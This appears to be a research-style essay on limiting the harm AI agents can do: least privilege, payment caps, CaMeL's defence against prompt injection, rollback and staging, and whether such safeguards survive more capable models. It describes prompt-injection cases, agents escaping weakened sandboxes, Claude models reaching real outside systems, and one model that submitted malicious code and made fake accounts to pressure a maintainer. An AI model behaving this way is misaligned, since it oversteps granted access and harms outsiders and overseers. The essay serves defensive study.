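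Complete checking, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "complete mediation", has to cover actions by programs the agent starts and by other agents it calls. It also needs isolation to work, because careful checks on the payment tool are of little use if the agent can open its own connection to the internet. Silverlock therefore adds a second set of checks on the network. The company needs both sets because network checks can usually identify where a connection goes but not what a payment is for.

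Short-lived grants expire when the task ends, often within minutes, so a thief who later finds a credential in a log file can't use it. Silverlock also ties each credential to a secret key that the enforcement layer holds, so a stolen copy is useless on its own even before it expires.

An agent's privileges can also shrink during a task. Silverlock describes a finance agent that collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two company ledgers and posts a short summary to a staff channel. When the agent requests the ledgers, the enforcement layer closes the agent's connections to the processor and to outside support. It releases the ledger data only after every checkpoint has confirmed the change. The agent can then post its summary but can't send the ledgers to an outsider. The summary could still contain something it shouldn't, and Silverlock doesn't claim that every permitted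 output is safe.

Spending limits cap how much money an agent can spend in one action, and rate limits cap how many actions it can take in a given time. Without these limits, many useful privileges, such as permission to pay a supplier, would have no upper bound.

The checks can be very fast. On McCann's system, an action took a median of 0.23 milliseconds with checks and 0.24 without, which is not a meaningful difference. The main drawback of restricting an agent is that it can no longer do some useful work.

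### What the guarantee covers

The protection can be stated as a bound. Let G be the rights that people have granted, and let R(G) be the set of all effects that any sequence of permitted requests could produce. Then, for any model,

effects of the agent ⊆ R(G)

and the harm cannot exceed the worst outcome in R(G). The model's ability does not appear in this statement. A more capable model may find a bad outcome inside the set that a weaker one would have missed, so the actual harm can rise towards the bound, but it can't rise above it. All this assumes that the enforcement layer has no exploitable flaw and that G stays fixed while the agent works. Granting the agent more than it needs doesn't break the bound, but it makes R(G) larger and may make the worst outcome worse.

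Privilege limits restrict the effects an agent can have, but they don't determine which of the permitted effects it will choose. DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It can read the error logs, change the settings and run the job again. The job might finish if the agent loosens the numerical tolerance or removes the diagnostic that revealed the problem. The agent has permission to make both changes, but either could hide a real fault in the science. Its owners could protect the diagnostic by making it read-only, but they can't use permissions to determine whether a looser tolerance is scientifically justified.

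The people who write the policy can also get it wrong. McCann acknowledges that a system of this kind will enforce a bad policy just as it would a good one. In the earlier example, sending the browser's requests through the checkpoint would not stop the leak if the policy let the agent open any web address.

### How much can a payments agent lose?

Suppose that an agent can pay at most £500 at a time and make at most 20 payments a day, and that someone will discover and stop any misuse within two days. The company can lose at most

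£500 × 20 × 2 = £20,000

However capable the model is, the company can't lose more than £20,000 in payments, whether a weak model repeats a mistake or a strong one commits fraud. This figure excludes indirect costs, such as a supplier's penalty for late payment, and doesn't subtract any money the company gets back.

The enforcement layer imposes the first two numbers in the calculation, but the third is less reliable because it depends on people. A capable agent might delay discovery by making its payments look ordinary, and if discovery takes ten days, the company can lose £100,000. A total budget removes this weakness. Once the agent has spent £20,000, the layer refuses every payment until a person has checked the account and renewed the budget.

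How the layer counts payments also matters. If the count resets at midnight, a 48-hour period starting at noon covers parts of three calendar days, so the agent could make 60 payments and lose £30,000. A limit of 20 payments in any 24 hours keeps the total to 40. The limit should also apply to the company's whole account, because if each agent had its own allowance, an agent that could start nine copies of itself would have ten allowances to spend.

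The company might also let the agent raise its own payment limit, so that the agent doesn't have to ask for help with an occasional large invoice. If the account holds £2 million, the agent can then raise its limit to £2 million with one request and pay out the whole balance with the next. Both requests pass every check. The possible loss is now 100 times as large, and only the account balance limits it.

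The original calculation assumed that G was fixed, so it no longer applies if the agent can grant itself new rights. R(G) then has to include everything the agent could do with those rights. The power to grant rights is easy to miss, because an agent that can edit the file where the limits are stored also has it, even if its list of permissions mentions only files. By contrast, the right to add a supplier would leave the bound at £20,000, but would let all of that money go to a criminal.

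In Silverlock's design, an agent can ask for fewer rights during a task but never for more. Broader rights require a new task that someone has authorised. The system can suggest changes for future tasks, for example when repeated refusals have stopped legitimate work, but a person has to approve them. Requiring approval is sensible because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine.

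### CaMeL

A payment limit doesn't stop a stranger's email from influencing how the agent spends its £20,000. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request but none of the emails, files or web pages involved. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts information from it, but has no tools. A separate interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.

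For the office agent, the program might use the quarantined model to extract the supplier's name and the amount from an invoice. The program would then pay that amount if the supplier is on the approved list. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step that changes the bank password, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the email.

A hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model return the wrong amount or the wrong name. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against security policies. For example, a policy might require that the payee's account number come from the company's records, not an email.

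According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL guarantees that only the user's instruction and other trusted information determine the plan, and that the agent can't depart from it. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the agent follows, but can't add a new one. This too limits the effects the agent can have, and CaMeL sets the limit before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written.

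Permissions guard against some threats that the separation doesn't, because the separation assumes that the privileged model is trying to carry out the user's request. If that model worked against its owners, it could write a harmful plan, and only the security policies and the agent's other limits would restrain it.

### How well does CaMeL work?

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, to teams of agents that delegate work to one another. They ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%.

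GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark, even without protection. The researchers warn against concluding that it is immune in general, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model. In a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded at least once against every frontier model tested.

Two other teams reran CaMeL while testing their own systems. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses AgentDojo's banking tasks to compare CaMeL with and without its policies. *SecureClaw* (2026) covers the full AgentDojo benchmark. The table counts only the attacked runs that finished.

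| Rerun | Conditions | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2, policies off | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2, policies on | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues | MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 4 of 382 | 70.8% |
| Garby and colleagues | MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 0 of 357 | 37.5% |
| *SecureClaw* | Full benchmark, adapted version of CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |

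The protection is consistently strong, but it can make agents slower and less successful at their tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks while keeping task performance comparable. The reruns support the claim about attacks much better than the claim about performance. Both teams in the table were promoting rival systems and may not have got the best out of CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues, who built on CaMeL, also found that it lowered the success rate on a set of industrial tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), partly because the model has to write a whole program.

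CaMeL reduces performance partly because its planner has to anticipate every possibility before seeing any results, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a result and change course. Better models are better at planning this way. The loss was only 13.4 points for the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, so it may shrink as models improve.

The policies also stop the agent from completing some tasks, and a better model may not change that. In the reruns by Garby and colleagues, both models completed 37.5% of tasks with the policies on, because the policies forbid some of what the tasks require. For example, an outsider writes the amount on an invoice, so a policy against acting on untrusted amounts would prevent the agent from paying the invoice. The company could instead accept the amount from the invoice, take the account number from its own records and rely on the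 £500 limit to contain the remaining risk.

Garby and colleagues let their agent, Randori, make such exceptions before it reads any untrusted data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of ordinary tasks. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't prevent such attacks, because the user told the agent to follow the instructions in the file.

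One attack that got past CaMeL with its policies off shows how a plan can be too broad. The user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. The agent followed this plan, which allowed almost any action.

### Extensions and criticisms of CaMeL

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The first two agents treated this text as untrusted data, but the coordinator included it in its message to the third agent. The third agent's planner treated the whole message as an instruction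 from its user and added an email to the outside address to its plan.

The researchers' improved version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps all tool output out of the instructions. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded against it. Performance on the industrial tasks fell by another 3.2 points, though by less than one point for the two strongest models.

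CaMeL normally checks its policies as the plan runs, so an agent may do a lot of work before the interpreter refuses a step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before the agent uses any tool. It can enforce rules about the order of events, such as "no payment before a second person approves it". If a plan could break a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planner how, so the planner can repair it. For loops, CaMeLoT considers more possibilities than can actually occur, so it rejects some safe plans in order not to miss a dangerous one. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that judges every possible program correctly, but it allows a cautious one like this.

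An earlier critique, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), argued that Python's flexibility makes it hard to check a plan in advance. CaMeLoT partly addresses this by checking only the restricted Python that CaMeL's interpreter accepts. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also explains why isolation alone is not enough. If an isolated agent is allowed to send email, a hidden instruction can still make it send confidential data. CaMeL can refuse to send that particular email because of where the data came from.

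CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The rule "never email private data to a stranger" makes sense for an email tool, but the same mouse click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write much longer programs to cover many possible screens, averaging about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

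An attacker could still influence which branch of the plan the agent took. For example, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could lead the agent to click through to a malicious site, because the plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues used no security policies, and they expect any defence against this kind of deception to be probabilistic.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks secrets. For example, a program might set a variable to "not rich" only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that line and the interpreter never labels the variable as secret, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. A better model would not fix this flaw because it is in the enforcement layer. Garby and colleagues gave computer-checked proofs that their own interpreter has no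 flaws of this kind.

### What governments recommend

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists least privilege first among its ten principles for managing agents. It adds that any access beyond what the current task needs should require explicit authorisation. It recommends that developers build in checks and rate limits on tool use, that organisations using agents decide which actions need fresh approval, and that cloud companies provide isolated places to run agents.

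In Singapore, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's framework for agents calls on developers to limit each agent's tools and enforce those limits through authentication and authorisation. Draft guidance from the country's Cyber Security Agency recommends setting privileges separately for each agent in a system.

GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, has helped to develop a framework based on the actions an agent can take, such as making payments or running code. The framework uses the term "capabilities" for these actions, although they depend on the agent's tools and access as well as on the model. Khoo, Foo and Lee, in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2026), recommend stricter controls for agents that have more of these capabilities. They sort controls into those every organisation must adopt, those it should adopt or adapt, and those suited to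 high-risk systems. An organisation can apply this framework without knowing the model's test scores.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation suggest detailed levels of trust for agents' use of tools, depending on the setting. Chinese guidance is more direct. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology tells organisations not to let agents use administrator privileges. An industry alliance's guide to agents like OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, recommends strictly limiting what they can do and regularly reviewing their permissions.

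None of this guidance makes least privilege binding, as the Singapore Consensus acknowledged in July 2026. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but a log only helps people find out what an agent did. A company that gives its invoice agent administrator rights would be ignoring official advice in Singapore and China, but it would not break any rule on least privilege for agents. General laws on data protection or finance might still apply.

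## How much protection does reversibility give?

An agent can do harm without exceeding its privileges, for example by paying a false invoice within its spending limit. Reversibility reduces that harm afterwards. If people notice the mistake in time and can undo it completely, the company loses little, however capable the agent was.

### Why does a recoverable mistake need less foresight?

Someone has to predict whether a permanent action will turn out well, but with a reversible one they only have to be confident that they will recognise a bad result and can undo it, which is usually easier. A clerk who doesn't know what an AI agent is capable of, or how it matched hundreds of invoices, can still see from the bank statement that £500 went to a company nobody has heard of.

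Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument in *GoEX* for agents built on language models. They suggested letting the agent act and then checking the result. At the time, people usually checked a model's code or proposed action before running it, although code is hard to read. Patil and colleagues accepted that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

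Their software, also called GoEX, offers two protections. The first is the ability to undo an action, using a reverse action supplied by developers or written by the model. The model may get this wrong, so for files and databases GoEX can first test the reverse action on a copy. It can also keep the old version of a file, or leave a database change unfinished until the user confirms it. These two methods give a firmer guarantee but take more storage or slow the system down.

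The second protection, "damage confinement", is for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. GoEX restricts the agent's access, for instance by letting it read email but not send it. Patil and colleagues described this design but did not measure how often the undo worked.

### How can people undo or hold back an agent's actions?

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state, and rollback means returning to it. Rollback works well for files and programs inside the agent's isolated environment, where the enforcement layer controls everything, but not for a bank or a supplier's database. For those, a system can use compensating actions, which offset an earlier action without erasing it. For example, a refund offsets a payment, but both stay on the statement.

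*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. Between the agent's actions, the system freezes the agent's environment and copies its files and running programs. When the agent changes an outside database, the system logs the change and the old values. To roll back, it reverses the logged changes, starting with the latest, and then restores the local copy. It rejects any request it can't reverse.

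Planarian added only 1% to 3% to the time agents took on administration and database tasks. Rollback can also help an agent do its job, because the agent remembers the failed attempt and can try something else. An agent that could return to earlier points in a Mario game scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't. However, the prototype can reverse changes only in databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

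Staging keeps changes provisional until the whole task passes a check, so nothing has to be undone. In *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent edits a shadow copy of the files, and its messages wait in an outbox. After checking the task as a whole, the system releases or discards all the edits and messages together.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 multi-step tasks in which an unprotected agent always broke a rule. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14 of the violations before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. In a separate test on five failed tasks, Cordon rolled back the bad step and passed all 15 checks of whether work could resume. The researchers built the 45 tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well it would stop attacks that nobody foresaw.

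A delay, such as the company's one-day hold on payments, is a simple form of staging. The company can easily cancel a payment during the hold, but afterwards it has to ask for the money back.

Human approval is best kept for actions that none of these methods can reverse, because people who have to approve too many requests stop reading them. The system in *Parallax* (2026) takes a snapshot before any destructive change within its control, and its design calls for human approval of irreversible actions outside its control.

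### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

*Revisable by Design* (2026) gives a formal definition. An action a is reversible if there is another action, a⁻¹, such that

a followed by a⁻¹ = no change to the world

Deleting a file meets this definition if someone has kept a copy. Sending a message doesn't, because deleting it from the recipient's inbox won't make the recipient forget it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a complete record of that state, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Better backups can meet the first condition but not the third.

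Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five levels. The table applies these levels to some familiar actions.

| Level | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No effect | Nothing | Reading an invoice | Act freely |
| 1. Restorable | Putting back a saved state that no outsider has seen | Editing a private file that has a backup | Act, then tell someone |
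| 2. Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| 3. Hard to recover | Human help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can log in to an account | Ask every time |
| 4. Irreversible | No remedy exists | Emailing confidential data to a stranger; publishing model weights | Never act alone |

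A payment's place in this table depends partly on who receives it. An honest supplier will refund a duplicate, but a criminal won't, and the bank may or may not recover the money. The company therefore can't tell how reversible a payment is just from which tool the agent used.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because the developer can delete the file but not the copies people have downloaded. Publishing dangerous knowledge, such as a method for making a biological weapon, is similar, since deleting the page doesn't make people forget what they read.

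A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can stop further use. DeBardeleben recounts that when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the company briefly suspended both for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. A suspension can't undo what users have already done with a model's answers. A developer that has published the weights can't stop further use, so it has to judge the danger before release, using uncertain capability evaluations and forecasts.

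### How often does recovery work?

The survey *Always-On Agents* (June 2026) argued that researchers could describe systems for saving and restoring an agent's state but couldn't say whether any of them worked under realistic faults. Four months later, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) provided some evidence in *UndoBench*. They gave agents simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription, and introduced a fault partway through. In the main test, an outside service carried out the agent's request but the confirmation was lost. If the agent tried again, the customer could pay twice.

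Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation got lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the tasks they had completed without that failure.

With simple retries, two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered 21% to 22% of the time, compared with 43% for the Llama models. There were only 12 tasks, so the difference may be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that more capable models recover more reliably. Retrying also caused duplicate effects in 66% of Gemini's trials and 51% of GLM's.

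Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. The table shows how often the two newer models recovered on the four tasks that the researchers could interrupt at all three points.

| When the fault occurred | Simple retry | Check before retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before confirmation | 43% | 75% |

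The researchers solved most of the lost-confirmation problem by giving each request an identifying key and having the outside services ignore repeats. Across all 12 tasks, the newer models then recovered 97% of the time and caused no duplicates. This protection depends little on the model because the service enforces it. But Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that it can still fail if the agent writes its second request slightly differently, because the service may then treat it as a new one.

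Rollback can also cause an agent to repeat actions. If the company restores an agent to a point before it made a payment, the agent may have no record of the payment and may make it again. Wang and colleagues cite a study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated double payments and unauthorised forwarding of email after a rollback. To prevent this, the enforcement layer needs a record of outside actions that survives the rollback.

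### What does a 24-hour hold save?

The payments agent's limits allow it to lose at most £20,000 in two days, through 40 payments of £500. Suppose that the agent has gone wrong and all 40 payments are bad. The company holds each payment for 24 hours, and a daily review catches 90% of the bad ones. The expected loss is then

£20,000 × (1 − 0.9) = £2,000

The worst case is still £20,000, because the review could miss every bad payment. The likelihood of that depends on whether the misses are independent. If the reviewer has a separate 10% chance of missing each payment, it will almost certainly not miss all 40. But an agent that has found a way to forge a convincing invoice can use the same method 40 times. A review that misses everything in one case out of ten, and nothing in the other nine, also catches 90% on average. The expected loss is still £2,000, but the company has a 10% chance of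 losing the full £20,000.

Cancelling a payment may also fail. If d is the chance that someone detects a bad payment in time and r is the chance that the undo then works,

expected loss = £20,000 × (1 − d × r)

With d at 90% and r at 80%, the expected loss is £5,600. If nobody detects the failure, d is zero and even a perfect undo doesn't reduce the loss. DeBardeleben therefore thinks an agent's limits should depend on how likely people are to notice a failure, as well as how easily they can reverse it.

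An agent can reduce d by hiding its errors or by acting faster than people can review. A reviewer with time for 20 payments a day can check every payment under the current limit. If the company raised the limit to 200 a day, the reviewer could check only one payment in ten and would catch 9% of the bad ones. The company can prevent this by holding every payment until someone reviews it, even if that takes longer than 24 hours.

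Agents often miss errors even when no one is hiding them. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 68 of them, the agents' own records contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error in any run.

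Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have made the same mistake again. The sample leaves out runs in which agents caught their mistakes and succeeded, so it can't show how often agents fail to notice errors. The labels also came from an AI model. But the study shows that rollback often fails to help if nobody corrects the cause of the error.

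One remedy is to have something other than the agent look for errors. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a reviewer examines the agent's progress both on a schedule and when the agent asks for a rollback, because an agent that hasn't noticed it is stuck won't ask. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs by reading the evidence the agents ignored.

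### Why is reversibility hard to guarantee?

People often disagree about what is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi assigned each of 536 tools that agents use a level based on how hard its effects are to undo. When Sufi later rated 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the original label, and 67 were higher. One co-author's review is weak evidence about which labels are right, but it shows how much the labels depend on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change.

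Whether an action can be undone also depends on the circumstances. In the researchers' tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps before anyone approves an action, so people can inspect them first. But the system doesn't simulate the complete state after the action, so the steps may not work.

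Undoing a mistake can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi ran eight tests in which someone else edited a file after the agent had. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. A more selective method removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, but left the file for a person to fix when they were on the same line. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more work is likely to depend on it.

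Several reversible steps can add up to a permanent loss. Suppose an agent moves some files to a recycle bin that keeps them for 30 days, then changes the setting to one day. Anyone could undo either step that afternoon, but the files are gone by the end of the next day. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, writes a summary that reveals it and posts the summary to a staff channel. Each step looks routine, so a system has to check the whole sequence to detect the leak.

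Waghmare and Sufi's software uses a simpler rule. Once the agent has read any data, the software treats messages to unapproved destinations as irreversible. On recorded runs, this rule would have paused all 29 attacks that the researchers could link to a specific action. Requiring approval for every action that changed something would have paused 18 of them. It would have missed the other 11 because it doesn't treat visits to web pages as a possible way to send data out, the same gap as in McCann's example of the agent with a browser.

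An agent that can delete both a file and its backup can make the loss permanent. The enforcement layer should hold the backups and give the agent no permission token for changing or deleting them. The backups must also be kept for longer than it takes to notice a mistake. If the company deletes them after 30 days, it can't undo an error discovered on day 31.

**The cost of delay.** Suppose the hold and the daily review cost the company £9,000 a year in staff time and late-payment charges. They save £18,000 on average each time the agent goes wrong, so they are worth the money if that happens more than once every two years. The cost can be much higher when most of an agent's actions need approval. Agents completed 770 harmless tasks in Waghmare and Sufi's recorded runs, and all but 119 of those tasks would have stopped for approval at least once. Some work can't be delayed at all. For example,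 an agent that blocks cyberattacks would be of little use if each block took effect a day later.

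## Do these safeguards hold as models improve?

Limits on privileges hold at every capability level only if the enforcement layer has no exploitable flaw, its checks cover every channel, and people don't widen the permissions. There is strong evidence from 2026 against the first assumption when the enforcement layer is ordinary software. The other two depend more on the people who write the rules and grant access, but those people also come under more pressure as models improve.

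### Can software keep a capable model in?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack on its own. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest range in every run they completed.

The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find. It planted none in this one, so a model could succeed only by finding a weakness the builders had missed.

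| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The model would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs if its true success rate were below about 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less conclusive because AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

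The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and that AISI had switched off the models' own cyber safeguards. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an intruder who had already gained initial access would.

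The lack of defenders matters most, because the median run lasted 15 hours and an alert team might have noticed it. The head start from the error matters less for a company worried about its own office agents. Those agents already work inside its network, so the error made the test more like that case.

Isolation built from ordinary software therefore depends on capability after all. Such software is large, and it usually contains flaws that nobody has found. Suppose that a system has n flaws that would each let an agent out, and that a model has a chance p of finding any one of them, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least one is

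1 − (1 − p)^n

If the software has 20 flaws and a weak model has a 0.1% chance of finding each, the chance of escape is about 2%. For a better model with a 10% chance of finding each, the chance of escaping the same software is 88%. The model's skill makes no difference only if the software has no flaws, and nobody can establish that by watching weaker models fail.

The change can come quickly. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a smaller, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A company whose network resisted the best models that spring would have had little reason to rely on that result by November.

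In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular describes its tests of AI models on real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "elite" category. The results show that today's models can't pass every barrier, but not that the elite targets would resist a better model, and the rise from 17% to 39% gives some reason to doubt that they would.

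Isolation can also fail without an attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases because the search left out some tests with internet access. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Incidents of this kind led Anthropic to raise its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

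### What happens when the isolation has a gap?

Once an agent has a way out of its sandbox, the company's protection depends on whether the agent takes it. Anthropic has measured this by putting models in sandboxes it had deliberately weakened. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of one such test, with more than 1,800 scenarios. Claude Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

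These figures measure how the models behaved, not how strong a normal sandbox is. Mythos 5.2 used the gaps less often, but Anthropic calls it its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so the difference isn't because it was worse at finding them. Most likely, Anthropic trained it to behave better. That is good news, but capability-independent safeguards were supposed to make it unnecessary to rely on a model's good behavior.

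A rate of 3.1% is also too high for the model's restraint to be the only safeguard. If an agent met 100 such gaps and had a 3.1% chance of using each one, the chance that it would use at least one is about 96%. The rate in real use is probably lower, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting. But Mythos 5.2 very often suspects that it is being tested, and it might be less careful when it doesn't.

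A second Anthropic test measured what models do with things they find outside their sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave models routine jobs in weakened sandboxes and left something useful, such as a password or a file, just outside. According to Faisal, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but in only 0.6% to 1.6% used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. For Mythos 5, the second figure was 25.8%.

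The rate of reaching outside the sandbox is much higher here than in the other test because this test counts looking at an outside file, even if the model doesn't use it, while the other counts only use. Looking alone may still harm a company with confidential files.

When Anthropic described the sandbox to the models and listed six rules about its boundary, the models reached outside it 68% to 96% less often. Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on actions lowered the rate to between 0% and 3.7%. The test shows that rules help when a sandbox fails. It can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall", because every sandbox in the test had a deliberate weakness.

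### Can the checks cover everything?

Even a flawless enforcement layer checks only what its rules describe. Three kinds of harm can get past rules that look complete.

A capable model could reveal sensitive information by combining actions that are each allowed. Suppose an office agent may read staff calendars, look up which law firms the company has paid, and write to clients, and nobody has marked any of this information as secret. The model could infer from the meetings and payments that the company is about to be sold, and mention it in a friendly email to a client.

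The people who write the rules can't check every combination of actions by hand. An agent with 10 tools has 100,000 possible sequences of five tool calls, and an agent with 20 tools has 3.2 million, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. McCann argues that rules designed for last year's set of actions won't fit the combinations that become possible as people add tools and connect agents to one another.

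The bound on an agent's effects still holds in such cases, but it allows worse outcomes than the owners realised. Closing the agent's outside connections once it has read the payment records, as in Silverlock's design, reduces the problem. Tracking where information came from, as CaMeL does, also helps, provided someone has labelled the information as sensitive.

An agent that can't do something itself may persuade a person who can. A permission check doesn't prevent this, because the person acts under their own rights. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026)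 describes one case in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

This case shows that a model may try to pressure people without being asked to, but not that models are more persuasive than people. A company could prepare for models that are, for example by accepting requests for wider access only on a fixed form with no room for argument, and having someone confirm each request with a colleague in person. Staff will sometimes skip these steps, though, and a persuasive agent would give them reasons to.

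A chatbot with no tools can still cause harm by explaining how to do something dangerous. Its only right is to show text to a user, but that right covers any text the model could write. McCann deliberately leaves this problem out, because the method governs actions such as payments and messages, not the content of what a model says.

Least privilege barely helps here. Developers have to rely on refusal training and filters, which must prevent more harm as the model's knowledge grows. A developer can also restrict who uses the model, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners for defensive security work. That restriction works well against misuse by outsiders whatever the model knows, as long as nobody steals the weights. But Anthropic imposed it because of a large rise in capability, which someone had to measure first.

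### Do people keep permissions narrow?

People pay little attention to permission requests, at least on phones. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 others installing apps. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions an app asked for. In the survey, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

Those studies are old, and a clerk who approves payments for a living may be more careful than someone installing a game. But agents can request approval far more often than apps do, and approval rules would have interrupted most of the harmless tasks that Waghmare and Sufi examined.

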